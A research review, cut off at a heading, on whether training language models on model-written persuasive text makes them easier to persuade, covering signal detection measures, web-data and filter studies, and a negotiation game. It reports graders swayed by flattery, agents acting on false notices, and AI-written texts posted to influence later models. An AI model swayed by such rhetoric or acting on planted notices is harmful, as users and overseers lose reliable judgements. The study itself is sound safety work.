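# Does training on model-written persuasive text make language models easier to persuade?

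## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting what comes next in existing text. Early models learned from text written almost entirely by people. Other models now write a growing share of the training text, including persuasive text such as sales copy, fundraising appeals, debate speeches, and advice that plays on a reader's hopes or fears. It is an open question whether training on such text makes a later model easier to persuade, and in particular worse at telling a good argument from a bad one.

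Persuasive text here means text written to change a reader's beliefs or actions, whether by argument, emotion, authority or some other appeal. It need not be dishonest or successful. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 papers, starts from a narrower definition, in which persuasion must succeed and leave its target free to choose. The broader definition is more useful for training data because a model can learn even from a failed sales pitch. The survey also divides the roles AI can play into persuader, target of persuasion and judge of persuasion. The worry is that what a model learns from persuaders' text carries over to how it acts as a target or judge.

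The worry is right only if three conditions hold. Persuasive text written by models must reach the training data in some quantity. Training on it must change the model in a way that training on equally fluent neutral text would not. That change must make the model easier to persuade. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold, and no published experiment appears to have tested all three together.

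The last link could even work in reverse, because a model that has seen a great deal of rhetoric might spot it more easily. Inoculation theory in psychology proposes that a warning and a weakened version of a misleading claim make people harder to mislead later. Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) are among those who have tried this idea on language models, in *Beyond Belief*.

### How models learn from text

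Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual order of training, which begins with pretraining. The model goes through a vast collection of documents, predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The resulting model does little except continue text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may produce more questions about capitals.

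Fine-tuning turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The model is still trained by prediction, but on a far smaller set of requests paired with replies. Lambert says about a million requests are enough for an excellent starting point. Preference training follows, using pairs of replies to the same request, with one marked as better. In the older version, a separate scoring model first learns to give the better reply a higher score, and the main model is then trained to produce replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model directly on the pairs, without a separate scoring model. In both versions the model learns from the contrast between the two replies, so a persuasive reply moves it towards persuasion if marked as better and away from it if marked as worse.

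Distillation and self-training concern where the text comes from, so they can occur at any of these stages. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model. Most often the teacher writes replies and the student imitates them, but in some newer variants the student writes and the teacher rates each token. In self-training, a model learns from its own outputs or those of its earlier versions, often over several rounds. Lambert judges that replies from strong models have largely replaced human-written ones in fine-tuning data.

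### Three places where persuasive text can sit

A fundraising letter can enter training as a reply that the model imitates, a message that it learns to answer, or a document that it reads. The model may learn different things in each case, even if the wording is the same.

Training on the letter as a reply makes the model more likely to write such letters, but doesn't directly train it in how to respond to one. It could still plausibly do harm. If the assistant in the data always does the asking and never declines anything, the model may lose the habit of declining. That would fit a result in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), where a persuasion-trained model gave away most of its money in a bargaining game. But losing the habit of refusing is a different problem from losing judgement, and needs a different fix. Practice in writing appeals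 may also teach a model what they look like, which should help it recognise them.

When the letter is the user's message, its effect on the model depends on the reply paired with it. In fine-tuning, developers normally mask the user's message, so the model sees it but is trained only to produce the reply. A fraudulent notice therefore teaches the model to comply if the paired reply complies, and to refuse if the reply refuses. Kanaan and colleagues built a training set on this principle, with 249 false notices answered by refusals and 249 genuine ones answered by the requested action. Without the genuine notices, a model could have fitted the data perfectly by refusing everything.

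Pretraining documents aren't divided this way into message and reply, and the model is trained on every token, including those of the appeal itself. A model trained on the letter might pick up its claims, its manner, or the reaction that tends to follow letters of that kind. It learns something different from an editorial followed by a rebuttal than from the same editorial followed by a page of praise. The document case is therefore the hardest of the three to predict from first principles, and an experiment on imitated replies cannot settle it.

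### Resistance has to be selective

A model that rejects every appeal can't be persuaded, but it is also useless as a judge. Resistance to persuasion therefore means keeping a correct belief or a justified refusal under pressure while still accepting good arguments. Bozdag and colleagues require the same, because teaching a model interactively or adapting it to a user only works if the model is open to guidance.

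Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested this in both directions. They asked a model a multiple-choice question. If it answered correctly, they argued for a wrong answer over three turns; if it answered wrongly, they argued for the right one. The flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The test also measures the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrects. On a set of knowledge questions, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, had a flip rate of 51% and corrected 85% of its wrong answers. Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B corrected 99% of its wrong answers but had a flip rate of 97%, because it agreed with nearly any argument, right or wrong.

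So a flip rate alone is ambiguous. A high rate may reflect poor discrimination, meaning the model cannot tell sound appeals from unsound ones. It may also reflect response bias, a general readiness to accept or reject appeals whatever their merits, in a model that can tell them apart well enough but accepts too many of both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human observers, measures discrimination and bias separately.

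Suppose a model faces 100 sound appeals and 100 unsound ones. Let H be the share of sound appeals it accepts and F the share of unsound appeals it accepts. The theory pictures each appeal as leaving the model with some impression of strength, higher on average for sound appeals but with overlap, and supposes that the model accepts whatever lies above a threshold. Two formulas recover the hidden quantities:

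d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average impressions left by sound and unsound appeals, divided by the spread of those impressions. A d′ of zero means the model doesn't discriminate between the two. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative c means the model leans toward accepting appeals. Four invented models illustrate these measures.

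| Model | Sound appeals accepted | Unsound appeals accepted | Correct verdicts out of 200 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Credulous | 95 | 50 | 145 | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Stubborn | 50 | 5 | 145 | 1.64 | +0.82 |
| Undiscerning | 80 | 50 | 130 | 0.84 | −0.42 |

The credulous model tells sound appeals from unsound ones about as well as the balanced model does, but it accepts too many appeals overall. The undiscerning model is only half as good at telling them apart. Both accept 50 unsound appeals, so a test containing only unsound appeals would give them the same score.

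The difference shows when someone tries to make the models more cautious. If each model's threshold is raised until it accepts only 20 unsound appeals, the credulous model still accepts about 79 of the sound ones, while the undiscerning model accepts 50. A stricter instruction might therefore fix the credulous model, but any increase in the undiscerning model's caution also makes it reject many more sound appeals.

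Accuracy also doesn't show the direction of a model's errors. The credulous and stubborn models each give 145 correct verdicts but err in opposite directions. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a real pair like this on a test of when to call a software tool. The two small models had almost equal accuracy, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

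If a model accepts nothing or everything, z is infinite, so researchers add a small correction to the counts. A model that rejects all 200 appeals then correctly gets a d′ of zero. The sign of c depends on which response counts as positive. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count refusals, so a low c in their results means the model refuses readily. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion computed from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test, so it cannot be compared across tests.

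The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width. When a model gives graded ratings, we can instead use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen sound appeal gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that AUC requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. If the formulas' assumption holds, the balanced model's d′ corresponds to an AUC of 0.88 and the undiscerning model's to 0.72.

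### Discrimination and bias can move separately

The distinction matters because the two quantities do not always move together in practice. Kanaan and colleagues added example messages to the prompt of one small model before it rated the credibility of various texts. The criterion shifted by about 0.3 towards distrust, while the AUC moved by less than 0.005. The model rated texts as less credible but was no better at telling credible texts from others, even when the messages were unrelated to the task.

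Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same with refusals of harmful requests in 13 models. Changing the standing instructions mostly changed how willing a model was to refuse. It had a smaller and less consistent effect on the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but that ability differed greatly between models. If discrimination depends largely on the model and not on the prompt, it is reasonable to ask whether training raises or lowers it.

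Training can move the criterion alone. Dong and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it acted more readily, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. The original model also became readier to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers instead raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. A student that becomes more agreeable after distillation has therefore not necessarily become a worse judge, and finding out requires a test with both sound and unsound appeals.

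Training can also lower d′. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models before and after the training stages that follow pretraining, asking each whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The d′ of their answers fell by 0.34 on average. But simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states still separated the two kinds of text well, so the models had information that their answers didn't use. A fall in measured d′ may therefore come from a fault in how a model uses information to answer, which is probably easier to fix than a lack of information. None of these experiments used persuasive appeals as such, so they show that these effects could occur in persuasion but not whether they do.

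### Where a persuadable model does harm

Models already grade other models' work. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that flattery, appeals to consistency and similar phrases led graders of that period to give wrong mathematical solutions higher marks, by up to 8% on average. More recent judges can err the other way. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), when a judge changed its verdict after an emotional rewrite of an answer, the new verdict went against the rewritten answer 97% of the time. This is some reassurance that judges aren't gullible, but less that they are discerning, because a judge that marks down emotional wording regardless of content is still judging by the wording.

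Proposals to use models in courts and tribunals make it more important to know how easily they are persuaded. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how far the skill of the advocate, as opposed to the merits of the case, sways a model acting as judge. It also examines whether the arguments that persuade models are the ones human experts rate highly. Because legal questions often lack an agreed right answer, expert opinion has to be used in place of the labels "sound" and "unsound".

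Agents are models that act through software on a user's behalf, so they read messages from strangers. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), the strongest buying agents resisted manipulative sellers, but some small ones paid more to businesses that cited authorities or their own popularity. Agents may also act on messages they distrust. Kanaan and colleagues had five models rate false notices and then asked them to act on those notices. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of the cases they had rated untrustworthy. Anyone testing resistance therefore has to specify whether they are measuring what a model says about an appeal or what it does next.

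Developers also use models to help choose training data. As Lambert describes, models write requests, mark one reply as better than another and filter out poor replies. If the model used as a filter were easily swayed by rhetoric, it would let more rhetoric into the next model's training data. If that data made the next model easier to persuade, that model would in turn be worse at filtering out rhetoric.

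## How much model-written persuasive text reaches training data

Model-written text enters training data when crawlers collect it from the web and when developers generate it to train on. Researchers have reasonable estimates of both amounts, but the estimates don't separate persuasive text from other model-written text.

### Model-written text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest estimate of how much of the web is model-written. The researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They sampled 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. From each crawl, they sampled domains at six levels of prominence, based on how many important sites link to them, and then picked pages at random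 within each domain.

An estimated 24% of such pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

Detectors make many mistakes, so the researchers could not just count flagged pages. Their main detector, Open Pangram, is a small language model fine-tuned to recognise AI text. It caught 72% of fully AI-written texts on a standard English benchmark, but only 36% on non-English text. To measure false alarms, they ran it on pages archived before 2022, when almost nothing on the web was model-written, so nearly every flag was an error. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

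A simplified version of the correction shows why these rates matter. Let f be the share of pages that the detector flags, s the share of AI pages it catches, e the share of human pages it wrongly flags, and p the true share of AI pages. Then

f = s·p + e·(1 − p), so p = (f − e) / (s − e)

Suppose the detector flags 25% of the English-only pages in some group. With s = 0.72 and e = 0.045, the true share of AI-written pages is about 30%. If it flagged 25% of bilingual pages, that would be below the false-alarm rate for those pages, and so no evidence of AI text. Visokay and colleagues fitted a more elaborate model that lets error rates vary with language, length and type of site, and includes the uncertainty about those rates in the final figure.

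The real uncertainty is probably wider than their 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. They added a second detector for English pages, but in the fitted model it did barely better than chance on real web pages, so the correction depends heavily on Open Pangram. They also had no labelled AI pages from the web itself, and they rely on an assumption to distinguish a change in the amount of AI text from a change in how well detectors catch newer models' text. On benchmarks, the two detectors also tended to miss the same AI texts. The model does not allow for this, which would make the estimate too low.

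AI text is most common on commercial and little-known sites. It makes up an estimated 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, and 27.5% in the least-linked tier of sites but 11.6% in the most-linked. The two least-linked tiers account for 79% of the growth since late 2021. They consist mostly of personal sites and the sites of local organisations and small businesses, such as a dog-walking service, a roofing contractor and a financial planner. AI text is also more common on English-only pages (32.8%) than on pages with no English (17%).

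Many pages of this kind exist to win customers, so model-written web text may well be more promotional than web text in general. That is a guess, because Visokay and colleagues labelled pages by origin, not purpose. Their estimate also leaves out standalone short posts and most of the big social media platforms, where much persuasion happens.

A quarter of web pages may not amount to a quarter of the training data, because filtering can remove most of the source text. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) notes that some recent datasets discard around 90% of theirs. Some unwanted machine text still gets through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that output from tools meant to frustrate AI crawlers had reached Common Crawl and, in one case, the released pretraining dataset FineWeb. It concluded that curation keeps documents for their format without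 checking whether they are correct.

### Text that developers generate on purpose

Developers also produce pretraining text deliberately, mostly by having a model rephrase web pages. They give the model an instruction such as "rewrite this as a tutorial" and mix the output with ordinary web text. Emami Gohari and colleagues describe one public dataset, Nemotron-CC, in which rephrased text makes up 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens, or about 30%. Text produced this way is far more certain to reach training than a blog post, which a crawler might miss.

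The prompts' instructions therefore matter a great deal. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared twelve prompts, eight from earlier work and four of their own. For each prompt, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half original, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Their baseline was DCLM, a filtered dataset of ordinary web text.

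| Prompt | What the model has to write | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Math | A word problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |
| Table | A table of key information, with one question and answer | 14.83 |
| Diverse QA pairs | Questions at several levels, with answers | 14.58 |
| FAQ | Questions ordered from basic to advanced | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | Step-by-step instructions | 14.30 |
| None (DCLM web text) | | 13.77 |
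| Continue | An extension in the style of the original | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrite | A planned rewrite in the original author's voice | 13.72 |
| Distill | A condensed version | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia | A paraphrase in formal, encyclopaedic English | 13.14 |
| Knowledge list | A list of key information | 13.11 |
| Summarize | A standalone summary | 13.01 |
| Extract knowledge | Textbook-style passages | 11.81 |

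None of the twelve styles is persuasive writing, and most would remove much of a page's rhetoric. A fundraising letter turned into a table, for example, would lose much of its emotional appeal. "Continue" and "guided rewrite" are the most likely exceptions, since continuing a fundraising letter in its own style would produce more fundraising text. Neither beat plain web text in this comparison, so developers who follow benchmark scores have a reason to generate drier material. But the benchmarks cover knowledge, reading, language understanding and reasoning, and a model could become easier to persuade without its scores changing.

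Rephrasing can also bring back text that a filter would reject. The method behind "guided rewrite" was designed for low-quality documents, and Nemotron-CC rephrases both low- and high-quality pages. A sales page could come back with better prose and the same claims. Nobody seems to have checked how often this happens. Cost is unlikely to be much of a barrier, because Niklaus and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter generator generally did about as well as models many times its size.

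### How a quality filter chooses documents

Between the web and the training set stands the quality filter. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how developers build the common kind:

1. They collect a small set of documents that they consider good, and a sample of ordinary web pages.
2. They convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording.
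3. They train a simple classifier on these lists to tell the good set from the web sample.
4. The classifier gives every web page a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the good set.
5. They keep the top-scoring fraction of pages and discard the rest.

"Quality" here just means looking more like the good set than like the web. For an ideal classifier, the score of a document x is

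s(x) = p_good(x) / [p_good(x) + p_web(x)]

where the two p's are the probabilities of finding such a document in the good set and on the web. Suppose one style makes up 2% of the good set and 0.1% of the web, and another makes up 10% of the good set and 5% of the web. The first scores 0.95 and the second 0.67, even though the good set contains five times as much of the second. The filter rewards whatever is unusual on the web and less unusual in the good set.

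Some widely used filters are trained on good examples that are largely model-written. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) says the DCLM filter uses model-generated instruction data as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. Its good examples also include highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. IBM's GneissWeb dataset uses the DCLM filter and a second filter of its own. Emami Gohari and colleagues report that 190,000 of the second filter's 200,000 good examples are textbook passages, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by the model Mixtral. The other 10,000 are web pages that a larger version of Mixtral rated highly for educational value. All 200,000 bad examples are web pages that the larger model rated poorly.

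In that training set, authorship and quality almost coincide, so the classifier could do well by learning to recognise Mixtral's prose without learning anything about quality. It would then favour model-written pages, including persuasive ones. If models also prefer model-written text when they act as judges, that preference would add to the effect in filters that rely on a model's ratings, such as the one behind the FineWeb-Edu dataset.

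That is an inference, and Nait Saada and colleagues give a reason for caution. They trained models on increasingly strict selections of web text and measured how well each model predicted the good set. If filtering simply picked pages that resemble the good set, stricter selection should have kept improving the predictions. For most good sets it helped at first and then hurt, and for two of them the strictest selections did worse than no filtering. A model-written good set therefore doesn't guarantee that the filter will select text that resembles model writing. The formula does suggest that model-written prose had an advantage when it was common in the good set and rare on the web. That advantage should shrink if developers draw new bad examples from a web where a quarter of pages contain AI text.

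The measurements so far do not settle whether quality filters favour model-written text. In *Gaperon* (2025), researchers planted 35 documents of benchmark questions in a large body of web text and ranked everything with four quality classifiers, including DCLM's. The results suggest that a classifier's training examples strongly affect whether it ranks such material high. A filter can therefore favour a style, but the style tested here was that of exam questions. *HSS-Synth* (2026) reports that rewriting documents with a model put 159 more of them, in a sample of 10,000, into the top band of a quality rubric. That gain is small, and the rubric is not a web filter. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found that model-written imitations of YouTube comments remained usable after pretraining-style filtering, but this does not show that the filtering favoured them.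 A direct test would run human and model versions of the same documents through the DCLM or GneissWeb filter and compare their scores.

Filters may also remove persuasive text, whether a person or a model wrote it. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares four filters, one of which starts with a model scoring documents from 0 to 5. The scoring instructions put marketing and promotional text in the lowest band, along with spam and misinformation. A filter like that would remove a banner advertisement but might well keep an editorial or an advice column, which are persuasive without being promotional. If a model must be trained on rhetoric to recognise it, heavy filtering could weaken that ability.

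### Persuasion in ordinary chat replies

Model-written replies have largely replaced human ones in fine-tuning, so it matters how persuasive those replies are when nobody has asked for persuasion. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) used questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, to start conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Models also played the users. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then checked every reply, including its own, for 40 persuasive techniques.

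Of 7,657 model replies, 7,654 contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts. The high rate for models is less alarming because the techniques are defined broadly. The most common, "logical appeal", covers giving reasons and appeared in 68.9% of model replies. Framing, which means presenting a matter in a particular light, came second at 34.3%. Appeals to negative emotions were about 10 percentage points more common in the human comments than in the model replies. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of model replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of model replies overall.

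The comparison isn't quite even, because chatbots tend to write at length, and a long reply has more chances to contain at least one technique. The labelling was also uncertain, since two experts who labelled a sample of model replies agreed well overall but less well when rare techniques counted as much as common ones. Even so, the audit clearly shows that training a model to imitate chat replies exposes it to a great deal of reasoned advocacy, and to emotional support where the topic calls for it.

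A stricter definition, which counts only propaganda, gives very different numbers. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) ran a propaganda detector on news-style articles that models had written without being asked for propaganda. The detector flagged none of GPT-4o's articles, 14.4% of Llama-3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral 3's. Some of these flags are likely errors, since the flagged Llama articles contained only slightly more rhetorical techniques than the others.

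Published writing offers less direct evidence that models make text more rhetorical. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) scored research paper abstracts for rhetorical intensity and estimated how much of the text came from models. Groups of abstracts with more intense rhetoric also had higher estimated AI use. A check suggested that the AI estimator wasn't mistaking rhetorical human writing for model output. But the correlation doesn't show that models added the rhetoric, because authors who tend to oversell their work may also be more likely to use AI.

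### Whether a detector could find it

To measure how much of a training set is persuasive, or to remove that text, developers would need a program that recognises persuasion. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called Persuaficial to test whether AI-written persuasion is harder to detect than human-written persuasion. The source texts were persuasive news passages, diplomats' social media posts and arguments from Reddit. Four models produced new versions of each text in four ways: a plain paraphrase, a subtler rewrite, a more strongly persuasive rewrite, and a fresh text based on a short factual summary. This produced about 65,000 texts in six languages. Four models, without any special training, then classified each text as persuasive or not.

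The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that really are persuasive with the share of persuasive texts that the detector catches. For English, paraphrases scored almost the same as the human originals. Freshly written texts scored 9.75% higher on average and intensified ones 5.33% higher, while subtle rewrites scored 20.42% lower. The same pattern held in the other five languages. On news passages, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 for human-written persuasion, 0.90 for freshly written AI texts and 0.40 for subtle rewrites. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score fell less on the subtle rewrites, from 0.76 to 0.65.

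Two annotators checked 400 generated English texts and accepted about 98% of them as persuasive and true to the instructions, so a loss of persuasiveness in the subtle versions is unlikely to fully explain a low score. However, the annotators judged whether persuasion was present, not how well it would work on a reader.

Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that called everything persuasive would score 0.67. On the Reddit arguments, the four detectors did no better than that even for human writing, scoring between 0.62 and 0.67. More recent models may do better. A count of persuasive documents made with detectors like these would include most of the blatant appeals but miss many of the subtle ones, and chat replies that persuade unasked are more likely to be subtle.

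### Text meant for later models

Some people apparently post emotional AI text in the hope that future models will learn from it. The evidence is one observer's report, *The Rise of Parasitic AI* by Adele Lopez (2025). Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed they had awakened a personality in a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Many posted long, mystical texts by the chatbot about spirals, recursion and its own awakening. The texts often use the word "ache", which Lopez takes to refer to not existing after a chat ends.

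Lopez uses the word "spores" for files that record a personality so that a user can bring it back later or on another model. Spores are written for models to read, but usually for private use, and only some users spread theirs widely. Lopez instead connects the longer manifestos with training, and reports that many of them are explicitly meant to get their ideas into the data for the next generation of models.

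Lopez chose the cases by hand and did not count the texts or trace any of them into a training set. One commenter objected to the comparison with parasites and suggested that the users may simply be trying to help beings they believe to be sentient. Whatever the users' motives, the volume of their posts is probably tiny next to trillions of tokens of other text, but the posts are a rare case of model-written emotional appeals intended partly for later models. Lopez recommends that AI companies leave such material out of training.

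### The missing estimate

There appears to be no published estimate of how much model-written training data is persuasive. Any estimate would depend heavily on the definition of "persuasive". If giving reasons is enough, nearly every chat reply counts, whereas a propaganda detector flags anywhere from none to a quarter of a model's ordinary articles. The estimate would also have to describe the data after filtering and weight documents by length, since longer documents contribute more training tokens.

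The method of Visokay and colleagues would be a good starting point, except for how it measures false alarms. They could use pages from before 2022 because almost none of those were model-written. The web has always had persuasive text, so a persuasion detector's error rates would have to come from human labels, and readers often disagree about what counts as persuasion. For now, experimenters who add persuasive text to a training set have to choose how much to add without knowing how much real models get.

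## Experiments that train a model to persuade

The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to train a model on persuasion and then have other models try to persuade it. Sadab and colleagues have come closest to this. Before their training, a small model kept most of the money it was instructed to keep, and afterwards it gave most of it away. The change appeared from the first request. Its cause is hard to determine because the training data was unusual in several ways besides being persuasive.

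### The game

The game comes from *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026). In the version that Sadab and colleagues used, one model, the requester, has up to ten turns to raise money for a cause. The other, the holder, has just won $100 in a lottery. Its instructions put keeping the money first but let it donate or invest if that seems reasonable. Only the holder knows how much is left. The requester may use emotion, urgency or logic, and may make up a story about the people it wants to help, but it may not threaten or deceive. Both models write private reasoning before each message. A third model reads the holder's replies and records any definite promise of money. On 60 randomly chosen replies, its figures differed from those of human readers by 22 cents on average.

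Fifteen models played 1,049 games, and each met every other as both holder and requester. The researchers estimated that the holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variance in the amounts transferred and the requester's for 2%. Most of the rest was variation from game to game. A few extreme models widened the gap between the two roles. Without the three holders that lost almost nothing and the two models that the researchers had trained themselves, the shares were 22% and 4%.

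Changing the appeal made little difference either. In half the games the requester raised money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group in a crisis. Requesters named an individual in 80% of messages for one person and 44% of messages for a group, but holders gave similar amounts: 19.8% of the $100 for one person and 22.0% for a group.

So the outcome of this game depends mostly on the model that holds the money, which makes the game a sensible way to test whether training affects the holder. Holders may differ partly in how strictly they follow the instruction to keep the money. Sadab and colleagues ran no games without that instruction, so their results can't rule this out.

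### What persuasion training did to a holder

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 8,000 persuasive dialogues, about 1.9 million words in total, on charity, health, finance and five other subjects. The model learned to imitate the persuader in every dialogue. The fine-tuned model then played the same fourteen opponents as the original model, with the same prompts.

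| Qwen3-8B as holder, from Sadab and colleagues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the $100 given away | 12.4% | 83.5% |
| Games won | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| Games with a gift on the first turn | 14% | 71% |
| Average given on the first turn | $4.71 | $29.78 |
| Compliance words per 1,000 words of private reasoning | 36 | 76 |
| Resistance words per 1,000 words of private reasoning | 42 | 14 |
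| Turns on which the reasoning names a persuasion attempt | 4.3% | 3.3% |

Training mainly changed how often the model gave money in the first turn. When it did give, the average gift was about $34 before training and $42 after (the average amount across all games divided by the share of games with a gift). The $34 figure is based on only about ten games, but it suggests that the original model was already fairly generous on the rare occasions when it gave anything.

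An early gift usually leads to further losses. Across the whole tournament, holders gave away everything in 4% of games when their first gift was $5 or less, and in 80% when it was $25 to $50. A model that stops declining opening requests can therefore lose nearly all its money without becoming worse at handling the rest of the conversation.

The change in the private reasoning is weak evidence, though it looks striking. The compliance words include "help", "generous" and "deserve", and the resistance words include "keep", "cautious" and "verify". The researchers acknowledge that some of these words just state the decision. A model that has practised thousands of persuasive appeals, some of them for charity, would also probably use more charitable vocabulary whatever it decided.

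The last row of the table, which is more relevant to judgement, counts the turns on which the model's reasoning mentions manipulation, guilt, an emotional appeal or something similar. The original model hardly ever mentioned these, yet it kept most of its money. If such mentions are a fair guide to whether it noticed persuasion, it didn't protect its money by explicitly noticing persuasion, so training had little of that ability to remove.

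It is also unclear whether the training made the model much more persuasive. As a requester, the fine-tuned model obtained an average of 19.8% of its opponents' money, compared with 9.1% for the original. But technical failures ended 35 of the original's roughly 70 games as requester on the first turn, and those games counted as zero. Excluding them raises the original's average to about 18%, which would mean that the training made the model only slightly more persuasive, while making it much worse as a holder.

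### Other explanations for the change

Some of the most likely causes lie in how Sadab and colleagues prepared the dialogues. They removed hedging from the text and added a short empathetic opening to most of the persuader's turns. The dialogues also contained almost no refusals. The model practised thousands of replies with these features, any of which could make a holder more generous even if the arguments had no effect. An empathetic opening alone might matter, because it influences the words that follow. Sadab and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not run the obvious control, a similar set of dialogues that includes refusals.

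Charity was one of the eight subjects, so training the model to argue that people should donate may also have made it favour donating. This change in preference would not necessarily make it easier to persuade of anything else. Testing the model with appeals that contradict its training, such as an argument for cancelling a donation, could help distinguish a preference for donating from a general increase in persuadability.

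Fine-tuning on only harmless requests can also make a model less cautious, and Sadab and colleagues note that this resembles their own result. It is unclear how much of the change came from persuasion in particular, because there is no version of Qwen3-8B trained on 8,000 neutral dialogues to compare against.

The two versions also ran under different conditions. The researchers reached the original model through an online service, but ran the fine-tuned one locally in quantised form, with its weights rounded to save memory. This difference is hard to dismiss because an untuned Qwen model in their other experiment, also quantised, gave away 94.8% of its money. That model is half the size of Qwen3-8B and faced different requesters, so the comparison doesn't show that quantisation caused the losses. It does show that a small model can give away this much without any training on persuasion.

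A second fine-tuned model adds little support. Sadab and colleagues used the same method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which then gave away 43.0% of its money, but they did not test the model without this training. Two small models they had not fine-tuned, Mistral-Nemo and Gemma-3-4B, gave away 42.8% and 38.8%. Only one before-and-after comparison therefore supports the claim that persuasion training makes a holder give away more money.

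Even with perfect controls, this game could not show whether the holder had become worse at telling deserving appeals from undeserving ones. Requesters make up their causes, so the holder has no facts to check, and no appeal is labelled as more deserving than another. Every gift counts as a loss, so a holder that had only become more willing to give would produce the same results.

The experiment also doesn't test the "model-written" part of the hypothesis. Sadab and colleagues say the dialogues came from public collections of persuasive text, but don't say how many were written by people and how many by models.

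### Imitating holders that never lose

Sadab and colleagues also trained a model to resist persuasion. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two models from xAI, had won every game they played as holders. The researchers collected 842 of their replies from games in which the requester got nothing, and trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct to imitate those replies. Before training, the Qwen model gave away 94.8% of its money, and its games lasted 2.4 turns on average. Afterwards it gave away 1.0% and kept the full $100 in 98% of games.

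This comparison is cleaner than the one with Qwen3-8B because the researchers used the same quantised model for both versions and only switched the added training weights on or off. The result is strong evidence that training on a modest amount of model-written text can change how a holder behaves.

The test does not show whether the student became more discerning, because a student that had learned to refuse every request for money would have scored almost perfectly. All the student's training examples came from games in which the holder gave nothing, and they had the same format as the test. A fairer test would include requests that the holder's instructions told it to grant, much like the genuine notices in Kanaan and colleagues' training set.

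The researchers trained another copy of the same student to ask for money by having it imitate 595 messages that DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote in games where they raised some money. Against two other small models, the share it obtained rose from 43.6% to 68.0%. The gain was smaller in an earlier run with a slightly different pair of opponents, and could have been due to chance. Against the student trained to refuse, it obtained only 2.1%.

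This asking copy would be well suited to testing the hypothesis, because it was trained on persuasive text written entirely by models and an untrained version was available under the same conditions. Having it play as a holder would show whether the training had made it more willing to give things away, but Sadab and colleagues report no such games. The untrained student already gave away nearly everything, so the test could hardly detect an increase. A student that started near the middle of the range would be better.

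### Whether good persuaders are poor resisters

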